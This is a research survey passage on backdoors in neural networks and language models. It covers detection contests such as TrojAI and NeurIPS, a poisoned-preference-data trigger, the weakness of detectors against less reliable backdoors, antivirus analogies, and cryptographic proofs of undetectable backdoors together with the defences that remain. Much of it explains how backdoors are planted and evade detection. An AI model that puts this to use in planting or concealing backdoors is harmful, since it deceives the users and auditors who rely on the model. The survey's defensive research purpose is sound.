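TrojAI's organisers normally accepted a backdoored model only if its trigger worked reliably, but an attacker may be satisfied with a less reliable trigger. If attempts are independent, a backdoor that works on 30% of them has about a 97% chance of working at least once in ten. Such a backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave a weaker trace for a detector to find.

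The organisers had many models left over that had failed to meet the entry requirements, and they used some of these to test existing detectors. They did this for two rounds:

| | Question answering, August 2023 | Large language models, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for the original backdoors | Score above 0.75 on triggered inputs | Attack success above 95% for every trigger |
| Weaker backdoors in the new test | Mostly 0.1 to 0.4, none above 0.6 | 95% or less for every trigger, in 12 models |
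| Detectors | Every submission up to March 2024 | Each team's best, with results for the top four |
| Original ROC-AUC | Varied | 1.00 for all four |
| Result on the weaker backdoors | Median drop of less than 0.05 | Varied widely, with the worst at about guessing |

(The score for question answering is F1, which measures how closely the model's answers match the attacker's intended ones and runs from 0 to 1.)

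The question-answering detectors had a surprisingly small median drop in score, considering how much weaker the backdoors were. Reese and colleagues found no strong relationship between a detector's original score and how far it fell, which suggests that the median drop wasn't small just because it included poor detectors whose scores had little room to fall.

The language-model round is more worrying because all four detectors had looked perfect. A backdoor in this test could still have worked on, say, 90% of attempts, so a detector may fail even when the backdoor is not very weak. The individual scores are imprecise because there were only 12 weaker models, and Reese and colleagues do not establish why the detectors differed so much. A detector that looks for a strongly memorised response might well miss one that the model has learned less thoroughly.

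These weaker backdoors were failed attempts at strong ones and weren't designed to evade detection. An attacker who deliberately looked for the weakest useful backdoor might evade detection better, or some detectors might still catch it, as they did in the question-answering round.

### The Trojan Detection Challenges of 2022 and 2023

A separate series of contests took place at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The organisers of the 2022 contest planted backdoors designed to be hard to detect. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that entrants greatly improved on strong existing methods, both at detecting backdoors and at reconstructing their triggers. When a detector fails on a new kind of backdoor, skilled people working on the problem may therefore soon find a better method.

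The 2023 contest moved to language models and had a different task, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. Entrants received a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. They were given all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The model came in two sizes, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

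Nobody had to decide whether the model contained a backdoor, because everyone knew that it did. An entrant's score was the average of two measures:

- Recall compared each planted trigger with the closest of the entrant's guesses, according to how many words and phrases they shared. A perfect match scored 1.
- The forced-target score measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when somebody entered the guessed trigger. It ignored whether the guess resembled the planted one.

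On the smaller model, the winning team achieved a forced-target score of 0.987 but a recall of only 0.167. Maloyan and colleagues calculate that random sentences similar to the known triggers would have achieved a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because ordinary sentences share some words. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (Maloyan, 2026) puts this baseline at about 0.14. On either figure, the best entrants could make the model produce nearly any target text but had learned almost nothing about the planted triggers.

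This is because the model had many unintended triggers, inputs that produced the target text although nobody had planted them. When researchers started a search from a planted trigger, the search often moved away from it because other inputs that worked better were easy to find. In the final phase, the organisers tried to make the planted triggers stand out more, but only partly succeeded.

Trigger inversion on language models therefore has another difficulty besides the jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues kept finding. Even in a model that has a backdoor, an input that produces the backdoor behavior may be only an accidental by-product of the planted trigger. Deleting that input from users' prompts would not stop the planted trigger from working.

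The contest led to better search methods. The winning team used an algorithm called GCG, whose standard version had a forced-target score of only 0.068. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes an entry, possibly the same one, that won one of the contest's tracks.

Their team noticed that searching for one target's trigger was much faster when they started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the two texts had nothing in common. This suggests that fine-tuning made the model receptive to triggers in general, though nobody has explained how.

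Maloyan concludes that developers should put more effort into controlling training data than into auditing finished models. This is sensible advice for companies that train their own models, but it does little to help people who download models from strangers.

### Comparing sibling models, and recognising a trigger by eye

In 2024, SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted a contest on five Llama-2 models. Each contained a universal trigger that anyone could add to a harmful request to make the model comply. The organisers had planted the triggers by poisoning the human preference data that developers use to make a model safe. Reese and colleagues, who later studied one of the five models, report that its trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", placed at the end of the prompt.

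The winners could narrow the search to a small number of suspicious tokens by comparing the five models. The models came from the same base and differed mainly in their triggers, so a token that belonged to one model's trigger tended to have an unusual internal representation in that model. This shows how much a reference model helps, even if it has a backdoor of its own. But an ordinary user rarely has four other versions of a suspect model, each with a different trigger.

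Another contest at the same conference tested whether people could recognise a trigger that software had reconstructed. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier and told entrants what 12 of the triggers were. They then showed the reconstructions to 100 people, who chose from eight possible descriptions. Reese and colleagues report the results of a TrojAI group whose method came second. From its reconstructions, 92% of people correctly identified a clownfish patch and 85% a fork, but only 3% identified an apple, fewer than the one in eight expected from guessing. Like most of its rivals, the method also did badly when the trigger was a texture over the whole picture, such as elephant skin or wood grain.

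The European Space Agency ran a similar competition for forecasting models, which predict how a series of measurements will continue. In these models, a trigger is a short pattern in the measurements that distorts the forecast that follows. A search for triggers can adjust measurements or pixels gradually, but not words, so success on forecasting models would not show that the same approach works on language models.

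### How planted backdoors differ from real ones

The way organisers plant a backdoor can make it unrealistically easy to find. In an early version of TrojAI's language-model round, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase came up so often during fine-tuning that the model would complete it whenever somebody typed "mercury", so the organisers had to develop subtler triggers.

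Even a small choice in how organisers train the backdoored models can change a detector's score, so the score can reflect that choice as much as the detector's ability. In the April 2024 round, Reese and colleagues trained probes to recognise backdoor activity inside the models. The probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the models' training examples had put the target text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the target text could appear anywhere after it.

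Entry requirements also favour conspicuous backdoors. TrojAI had 28,235 models left over, more than it used. Some were surplus, but others, including backdoored models whose triggers did not work reliably enough, failed to meet standards that an attacker would not have to meet.

Another choice made TrojAI harder than real auditing. The organisers trained models from scratch whenever feasible, so that each started from different random weights and teams had no common base model to subtract. Many models on public hubs are fine-tunes of a well-known base, which an auditor can often obtain. Reese and colleagues say that comparing a model with its base makes detection significantly easier. TrojAI's weight-analysis results on models trained from scratch may therefore understate what an auditor with the right base model could do.

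Contests also give entrants information that an auditor would lack. The 2023 challenge disclosed every target text, and the SaTML entrants knew that the triggers made the models give harmful answers. When every model in a contest has a backdoor, entrants can keep searching until they find one, but an auditor has to decide when to stop and call a model clean. TrojAI included clean models, but about half of its models had backdoors, presumably a far larger share than on any hub.

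### Jane Street's three models

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle consisting of three language models with hidden triggers. Each had 671 billion parameters, about 75 times as many as the largest model in TrojAI. Three entrants fully solved the first model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

The three solutions show that people can work out a planted backdoor even in a model of this size. They can't be used to estimate a general detection rate, because entrants were looking for triggers they knew existed and three models are too few. The two unsolved models are also hard to interpret, because an entrant could have found strong signs of tampering without working out the whole backdoor. That evidence might be enough for a company deciding whether to install a model.

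## What the history of antivirus software does and does not teach

Competition organisers plant their own backdoors because nobody has a collection of real ones. Antivirus software has faced real attackers since the late 1980s, so its record is the closest thing to a precedent for model scanning. The comparison is nearly exact for malicious payloads but only an analogy for backdoors in the weights, and some parts of that analogy are much more accurate than others.

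### The antivirus record

The first antivirus programs searched files for signatures. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) explains that researchers would analyse a new virus, choose a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of it and in no other program, and add the sequence to the scanner. This worked while viruses made identical copies of themselves. Virus writers then began to encrypt most of the virus differently in each infected file. Only the short decryption routine stayed the same, so signatures had to be short too, which made them more likely to match harmless programs by chance. Later, polymorphic viruses changed the decryption routine as well, and some could produce far more versions than any list of signatures could cover.

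Antivirus companies responded by running each suspect program inside a simulated computer. Once a virus had decrypted itself, the scanner could find its signature in the simulated memory. Nachenberg, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, reports that virus writers often spent weeks or months on a polymorphic virus, and a researcher could now add detection for it within hours. It was difficult to decide how long to run each program. Five minutes per program would have caught almost every polymorphic virus but made the scanner too slow to use, and a scanner that stopped early could miss a virus that started with instructions that did nothing.

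Heuristics vary widely in how much new malware they catch. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) froze 12 products on 3 March 2015, cut off their internet access and tested them on 1,463 pieces of malware that first appeared shortly afterwards. Using heuristics and behaviour blocking, the products stopped between 47% and 99% of the samples and wrongly flagged between 1 and 77 clean files. A scanner that flags files more freely will catch more malware, but the quality of its heuristics also matters. Bitdefender stopped 99% with 9 false alarms, while Avast stopped 67% with 77.

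Unlike signatures, sandboxes can detect unfamiliar malicious code, but only if it misbehaves during the analysis. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, ran more than 180,000 Windows programs and looked for 53 known techniques for detecting or obstructing such analysis. Over 40% of the malware from 2020 used at least one, compared with about 30% in 2016. The true share may be higher, since the researchers could only count techniques that were already documented. Four of the techniques were also common in harmless programs, so finding one of those four does not show that a program is malicious.

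Services such as VirusTotal collect verdicts from many antivirus engines. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for over a year. For about 91% of the files, at least one engine changed its verdict. More than half of the changes were reversed the next day. Some engines also tended to agree with one another, so detections by five engines might be much weaker evidence than five independent detections. Treating a file as malicious if a few engines flagged it worked fairly well, except on harmless programs whose developers had disguised the code, as companies sometimes do to prevent copying.

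The methods work best together. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) ran 20 products against 10,000 recent and common samples. Scans without internet access detected 91.2% on average, and scans with access detected 96.8%. The testers then ran the samples that the scans had missed, and behaviour monitoring raised the average share of malware stopped to 99.79%, with an average of 14 false alarms. This test was easier than the one in 2015 because the vendors had at least a month to study the samples beforehand.

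### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

The remaining errors are not only a matter of poor engineering. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. Here a virus means a program that infects other programs with copies of itself, which may differ from the original. The proof works by contradiction:

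1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, *D*. It gives an answer for every program, and the answer is always right.
2. Somebody else can then write a program, *P*, that starts by running *D* on *P* itself.
3. If *D* answers "virus", *P* stops without infecting anything. *P* is therefore not a virus, and *D* was wrong.
4. If *D* answers "not a virus", *P* infects another program. *P* is therefore a virus, and *D* was wrong again.
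5. *D* is wrong about *P* whichever answer it gives, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Cohen argued that watching a program's behaviour does not avoid the problem. A compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run, can compile a new version of itself. That makes it a virus by Cohen's definition, but it acts like one only when someone gives it that input. To predict its behaviour, a detector would have to judge every input as well as the program. This part of the argument comes closest to describing a backdoored model, which also misbehaves only on certain inputs.

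Chess and White, two IBM researchers, later proved a stronger result in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000). For some viruses, no error-free detector exists, even if the analyst has a copy of the virus and understands it completely.

These proofs apply to the custom code in a model's repository, since that code is an ordinary program. They apply less directly to the weights, because *P* has to be able to run the detector, whereas a neural network performs a fixed series of calculations for each token. If prompts and replies have a maximum length and the model always chooses the most likely token, a tester could in principle try every prompt, but there are far too many to do so in practice. Evans makes a similar point in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* about real computers, which have finite memory, unlike the idealised machines in the proofs. For weights, the limits established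 in cryptography are more relevant than Cohen's argument.

### Why antivirus software was useful anyway

Cohen's proof shows that every detector makes a mistake on some program, but that program may be one that nobody would write except to prove the point. Chess and White note that antivirus software would give false alarms on a huge number of possible programs, but nobody minds because those programs will never be on anyone's computer. A practical detector has to catch the working copies of a virus and leave alone nearly all the programs people actually have.

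Real attacks were also much less varied than the theory allows. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) recorded virus incidents among several hundred thousand office computers over six years. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses ever appeared, and ten viruses caused over two thirds of the incidents in the most recent year. A scanner could therefore prevent most incidents with signatures for a few viruses. Organisations that used antivirus software and reported incidents centrally had noticeably smaller outbreaks.

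Worldwide, however, antivirus software had less effect than a change of operating system. Viruses that infected program files became rare after 1992, while those that infected the startup area of a disk kept spreading, although scanners could detect both. White and colleagues attribute the difference to Windows 3, which often failed to start if a file virus was active, so users had to clean up the computer before they could get back to work. Startup viruses usually didn't stop Windows from starting, so people did not notice them. The researchers made antivirus software and say they would have liked to credit it, which makes their conclusion more believable.

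The move from pickle to safetensors is a similar change in the environment, and it may prevent more malicious payloads than any improvement to picklescan. But the history suggests that attacks will continue wherever the new environment still permits them. The fake Qwen2 models of autumn 2026 carried their payload in custom code, which safetensors does not restrict.

### Matching the methods

Each antivirus method has a rough counterpart in model scanning:

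| Antivirus method | Counterpart for models | Shared strength | Main weakness on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Denylists of imports and hashes of known malicious files | Fast, and easy to share | Finds no learned backdoor unless someone has already identified that exact file |
| Heuristics | Statistical anomalies in the weights | Can flag an attack nobody has catalogued | Ordinary fine-tuning can produce similar anomalies |
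| Sandboxes | Running the model on test prompts | Disguising the file's contents does not help the attacker | The backdoor stays inactive without its trigger |

Hash matching is the antivirus method that carries over most directly to model scanning. KIberblick identified the malicious GGUF model on Ollama from its hash alone, without downloading it. Düzgün also released detection rules in YARA, a language that antivirus researchers use to describe patterns in files. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) recommends that whenever someone finds an infected machine, the organisation should check the machines around it. A hub could similarly check copies and fine-tunes of a malicious model, although a fine-tune's hash will not match the original's.

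A denylist of imports is broader than a signature because it can catch a payload nobody has seen before, provided the payload uses a listed function. But picklescan's denylist has gaps, as any list of known viruses does, and adding an entry closes only one of them.

An antivirus signature identifies a particular known virus. Researchers who study learned backdoors have borrowed the word for general symptoms that a new backdoor may lack and a clean model may have. Antivirus makers would call a test for such symptoms a heuristic. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a test of an image classifier's final layer, where each class has its own set of weights. In a backdoored classifier, the weights for the attacker's chosen class tend to stand out from the others. The test detected 98% of a collection of more than 650 backdoored models, with a false-positive rate below 4%. Microsoft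 likewise uses "signatures" for the unusual attention, leaked training data and tolerance for inexact triggers in its experiments.

### Where the match breaks

A virus analyst can disassemble a program into readable instructions. Nachenberg recalls that many researchers could recognise a family of viruses from its decryption routine alone. Model weights contain no instructions to disassemble. Khilar's detector could identify weights that revealed a trigger, but the backdoor still worked after those weights were reset to their original values.

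Almost every file virus took control at the point where the infected program started, so scanners could save time by following only the first few instructions. Nobody has found an equivalent place in a language model's weights that every backdoor must use. Reese and colleagues note that the traces of a backdoor vary with the model's task and architecture.

Antivirus companies also have many real samples, and victims and security teams keep supplying new ones. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) used records of 635,000 different malware samples submitted to one public collection, MalwareBazaar, in just over three years. No comparable collection of real backdoored models exists, so Huster and colleagues had to train their classifier on models built for research. AV-Comparatives can choose samples that are common among users, but someone testing a backdoor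 detector has to guess what attackers would do.

An antivirus company that misses a virus will usually hear about it and can send customers a new signature, but a company whose detector misses a backdoored model may never find out.

Testing a model also takes much longer than scanning a file. Picklescan takes a fraction of a second per model, whereas BAIT can take more than a day for even a small language model. Lelle's statistics on adapter weights were as quick as a file scan, but unreliable on a larger model.

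The sandbox comparison also fails because a backdoored model can answer every ordinary question without activating its backdoor. A polymorphic virus, by contrast, has to decrypt itself before it can do anything, so running the infected program for long enough exposes it. Malware that hides from sandboxes must look for signs of one, for example by querying the operating system about the hardware, and Maffia and colleagues could observe those queries. A model recognises its trigger through the same kind of arithmetic it uses for any other text, so a sandbox has no separate query to record.

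Scanning a model for backdoors is easier in one way than simple virus scanning, which needs an exact match. Cohen gives the example of a scanner that looks for the line "1234567" and misses a virus that uses "123456" instead. A model's backdoor often responds to part of its trigger, as Microsoft points out, so a search can succeed without finding the exact phrase.

False alarms are harder to resolve for models than for programs. An analyst can often clear a program by reading its code, and the vendor can then add the file to an online list of known clean files. AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms can be more common when a product is offline and cannot check such a list. But a clean model with a natural trojan may respond to some inputs just as a backdoored one would, and its weights do not show whether anyone planted that behavior. A list of clean models would also be of limited use on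 a hub that receives thousands of new ones every day.

### Allowlists, provenance and isolation

Microsoft uses the antivirus comparison but does not rely on it. It describes its backdoor scanner as one part of a wider defence that includes securing the development process and monitoring the model while it is in use.

Other researchers focused more on restricting what enters a system or what it can do. Cohen concluded in 1984 that only three kinds of system could be protected from viruses: those with no sharing, those that limit sharing and how far information can spread, and those that cannot treat data as a program. Cohen considered only limited sharing practical. Safetensors has since shown that banning executable data can also be practical if the ban covers just one type of file. That protection ends if the user gives the model control of an agent, because the agent may treat the model's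 output as commands.

Averlon and PickleBall both favor allowlists over denylists, and the antivirus record supports that preference. An allowlist is feasible for pickle files because legitimate ones need relatively few functions. Nobody could write a similar list of every acceptable reply from a language model. A company can instead allow only particular models from publishers it trusts, and use hashes and signatures to confirm that it has the right files. Those models could still have been trained on poisoned data, and Maloyan wants developers to control training data more carefully.

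Isolation can work without identifying the bad model beforehand. Evans describes running a suspicious program so that its changes affect only a temporary copy of the user's files, and sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect monitor that blocks harmful actions. The hard part is defining "harmful" so that the monitor doesn't also block useful work. For an agent, isolation could mean keeping saved passwords out of its reach. This would defeat a backdoor designed to steal them, whatever its trigger, but would not stop a coding model from writing code with a subtle vulnerability.

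## Theoretical results on what can be detected

Cryptographers have proved a more worrying limit than Cohen's. For certain neural networks, an attacker can produce backdoored models that no efficient test can reliably distinguish from clean ones. Other researchers have found conditions under which the defender succeeds. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the attacker controls.

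### What "undetectable" means

Cryptographers define undetectability with a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin and gives a tester either a clean model or a backdoored one. The tester knows the attacker's general method but not the trigger, and has to say which kind of model it is. The tester's advantage is

advantage = |2 × (chance of a correct answer) − 1|

A tester's advantage measures how much better than guessing it tells backdoored models from clean ones, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. A tester that is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger. An efficient tester that flags 90% of models with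 such a backdoor would also flag close to 90% of clean ones.

Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, like the customer of an online service. A white-box tester has the weights, as does anyone who downloads a model from a hub. The hub has the weights too, so it might find a backdoor that black-box testers cannot.

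### The first proofs and their premises

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, without the bank noticing.

The first premise is that the attacker controls the training. The second is a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain mathematical problem. The third concerns the type of network and differs between the two main results.

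The first result applies to any classifier, but only if the tester has just black-box access. It relies on digital signatures, which nobody can forge without the private key. Suppose the loan model reads part of each application as a message and another part as a signature, and approves the loan whenever the signature is valid. The company has the private key, so it can sign any application. The bank could run tests for years without triggering the backdoor, because finding a trigger would mean forging a signature.

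This defeats trigger inversion even if the bank has the weights, because no efficient search can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Seeing some triggered applications would not help the bank construct another. But a bank with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

The second result holds against white-box testers, but only for certain two-layer networks. The first layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the second layer. One version applies a cosine function to the first layer's output, and the other applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

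The attacker generates the first layer's random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern, and otherwise follows the agreed training procedure. For the cosine network, a tester who could detect the pattern could also solve lattice problems, which underlie much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For the ReLU network, the corresponding problem is planted clique, which is finding a tightly connected group hidden in a large random graph. Researchers widely believe that both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

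In these white-box backdoors, the same secret change works on every input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can learn the secret and use it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the cosine version, someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger manipulations. The secret may therefore give the attacker little extra power.

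The white-box proof by Goldwasser and colleagues covers only certain two-layer networks. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is therefore too broad a summary for a model hub.

### Larger networks and unlimited computing power

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) extended the white-box result to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which use the features extracted from an image to choose its class. An architecture without such layers would need a different proof.

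A pretrained model has no known distribution of "clean" weights to use in the guessing game. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored model with a clean one that has random noise added to the same layers. The noise is weak enough that the model should still classify pictures as before, so a fair detector must accept the noisy model as clean. In their tests, the noisy and original models gave the same classification for 97.2% to almost 100% of pictures.

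Distinguishing the noisy model from the backdoored one is provably at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether a large table of random numbers contains a faint pattern involving only a few unknown columns. The proof applies as the layers grow wider without limit, and does not establish how wide they must be in practice.

In the experiments, average attack success ranged from 60.8% to 99.6% across nine combinations of network and dataset. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, although one of them reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations. The backdoor sometimes reduced ordinary accuracy. For one network that reads house numbers, clean and noisy models averaged 94.3% and backdoored models averaged 85.2%. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could have caught many of these backdoored models with an ordinary accuracy test. In the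 best Vision Transformer results, however, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points and attack success was 99.6%.

Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the tester's computing power. Their proof covers deep feedforward networks, which pass data through their layers in a fixed order, under three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers that compresses the input, and training leaves it unchanged.
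- The later layers can stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs only by a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

If the first layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, the best possible tester has an advantage of roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that reduces a million numbers to 100, that is about 0.01, so the tester would be right about 50.5% of the time. A simple calculation on the weights achieves this advantage.

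The secret gives the attacker less power here than in the loan example. The attacker can use it to change any input into a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, but cannot choose the model's answer. This could cause a false match in a system that compares images, but would not make a language model write insecure code. A tester with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by brute force, but clean networks of this type contain them too, so finding one would not reveal tampering.

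In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to language models. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical, and point out that even the clean models in the proof must contain scrambled programs, unlike ordinary language models.

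| Result | What the tester has | Networks covered | What the proof assumes is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Queries only | Any classifier | Forging signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Weights | Two layers, with a random first layer | Lattice problems or planted clique |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Pretrained image classifiers ending in fully connected layers | Sparse PCA detection |
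| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep feedforward networks that meet the three conditions | Nothing for undetectability, but lattice problems for the secret to be useful |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Neural networks and language models containing scrambled programs | Problems that make obfuscation secure |

### Why poisoned data is a weaker tool

In the white-box results, the attacker manipulates the weights or the random numbers behind them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through poisoned training examples. The attacker has a secret rule for deciding which inputs count as triggers. It could be as simple as the presence of one word, or it could depend on a secret key. The rule reaches the model only through the labels on the examples, which show it when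 to produce the target behaviour. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker labels a set of examples with the secret rule and trains a model on them.
2. If the backdoor works, the model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from the examples.
3. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that follows the same rule.
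4. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work.

A poisoning attacker therefore cannot install a rule that only the attacker can learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the key made the rule too hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

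Under the theorem, a defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggered inputs, to read the rule. An auditor examining a new upload has no such examples. Kaneko suggests collecting them through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, or from records of past incidents. Trigger inversion could also provide examples for fairly simple rules, though the defender would then need more of them than the attacker did.

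The result is therefore most useful after someone has discovered a backdoor. A company with enough records of triggered inputs could learn the rule and block future triggers, instead of blocking known phrases one at a time. Kaneko states that reconstructing a rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor.

Khilar describes recovering trigger words from weights as a practical example of Kaneko's claim. But Khilar's auditor had no triggered inputs, so the theorem did not guarantee that the method would work. The method later failed against adaptive attackers, which does not contradict the theorem.

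Kaneko's theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as GPT-6 Astra did with small classifiers, manipulate the random numbers used in training, or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender examines one input while the model is in use and decides whether it is the trigger. They define the contest as follows:

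1. The attacker chooses a range of ordinary inputs and an original function *f* that answers yes or no to each input. The function must come from a known class *F*.
2. Chance selects the trigger from those inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
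4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · ε))

The ½ is there because the defender can always guess. ε limits how often the backdoored function can give a different answer, so a small ε means a backdoor that rarely fires. VC(*F*), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how complex the class of functions is. It is 10 if the functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers (1,024 in all) to some set of 10 inputs, but not to any set of 11. Θ means the formula is correct up to a constant factor.

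The defender learns a replacement function from the suspect function's outputs on a small random sample of inputs. If the backdoor rarely fires, the sample will probably miss it, and the replacement will behave like the original function without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and runs every replacement on the input being tested. If most of their outputs differ from the suspect function's output, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger.

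The proof gives a usable constant. With enough votes, the defender wins with a probability of at least about 1 − 15*d*ε, where *d* is the VC dimension. If *d* = 10 and ε = 0.00001, the backdoored function differs on at most one input in 100,000, and

1 − 15 × 10 × 0.00001 = 0.9985.

The defender wins at least 99.85% of the time. If the function can differ on one input in 1,000, the guarantee falls to 85%. A rare trigger helps this defender but makes a backdoor harder to find by ordinary testing.

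Large networks are much more complex than this example. For a network with a VC dimension of one billion, this calculation guarantees a 90% chance of winning only if the backdoor fires on fewer than about one input in 150 billion. A long random trigger could be that rare, but the general strategy would take far too long to run.

Christiano and colleagues studied defenders with limited computing time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, which is broad enough to include obfuscated programs.

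They also found that defence is easier than learning for decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer. In a tree of limited size, a random input is unlikely to reach a deep answer, such as one after 30 questions. An attacker who wants to change the tree's answer on very few inputs needs such a deep branch in either the original or the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject any input that needs too many. Nobody has found a comparably simple check for language models.

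### Which assumptions fit a hub

An uploader can control everything about a model, including its training data, random numbers, final weights and trigger. The attackers in the white-box proofs fit this situation best. Kaneko's attacker resembles an outsider who poisons an honest developer's data. In the contest that Christiano and colleagues define, the trigger is chosen at random, which a malicious uploader would not allow. They note that inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

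The proofs cover networks that differ from most language models on a hub, which have neither a frozen random first layer nor scrambled programs inside them. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether their method works for language. The proofs therefore neither establish that anyone can plant a practical, undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model nor show that existing detectors would find one. Pretrained image classifiers are closer to the networks in the proofs, but the loss of accuracy in some experiments shows that a guarantee about ever-larger networks may not hold for a particular model.

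An auditor can also use information that the guessing game leaves out, such as a reference model. Comparing an image classifier with the reference could reveal that someone had altered its final layers, even if the auditor could not tell whether the change was noise or a backdoor. A cautious company could reject the model for that reason alone. The comparison would be impossible if the uploader had trained the classifier and never published a clean version.

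### Defences the proofs leave open

The proofs concern detecting backdoors, so they do not limit defences that work without detection, such as isolating an agent from saved passwords. Reese and colleagues recommend filtering at run time and continuous monitoring, along with checks on where data and models came from.

Retraining may also remove an undetectable backdoor, but the results vary widely. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the altered layers of their models on a few hundred clean pictures. Average attack success fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for one type of network on house numbers, but stayed above 99% for two others on photographs of everyday objects. Ordinary accuracy often recovered quickly while the backdoor remained, so a user could wrongly think the repair had worked.

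An attacker can also prepare for retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change it. A user would presumably notice that training had no effect and could reject the model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive retraining.

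Another defence is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can neutralise triggers that change an input only slightly, if the correct answer does not vary sharply between similar inputs. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design a trigger that makes a larger change.

Buyers who commission a model can ask for a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. This alone would not stop the white-box attack on two-layer networks, in which the trainer follows the procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The buyer would also have to supply or verify those numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training, and the approach is much harder to apply when the buyer also relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

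Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using their backdoor to prove who trained a model. A developer could plant a secret in a network of the type they studied and reveal it later. Like a signature, this would not show that the model is safe.
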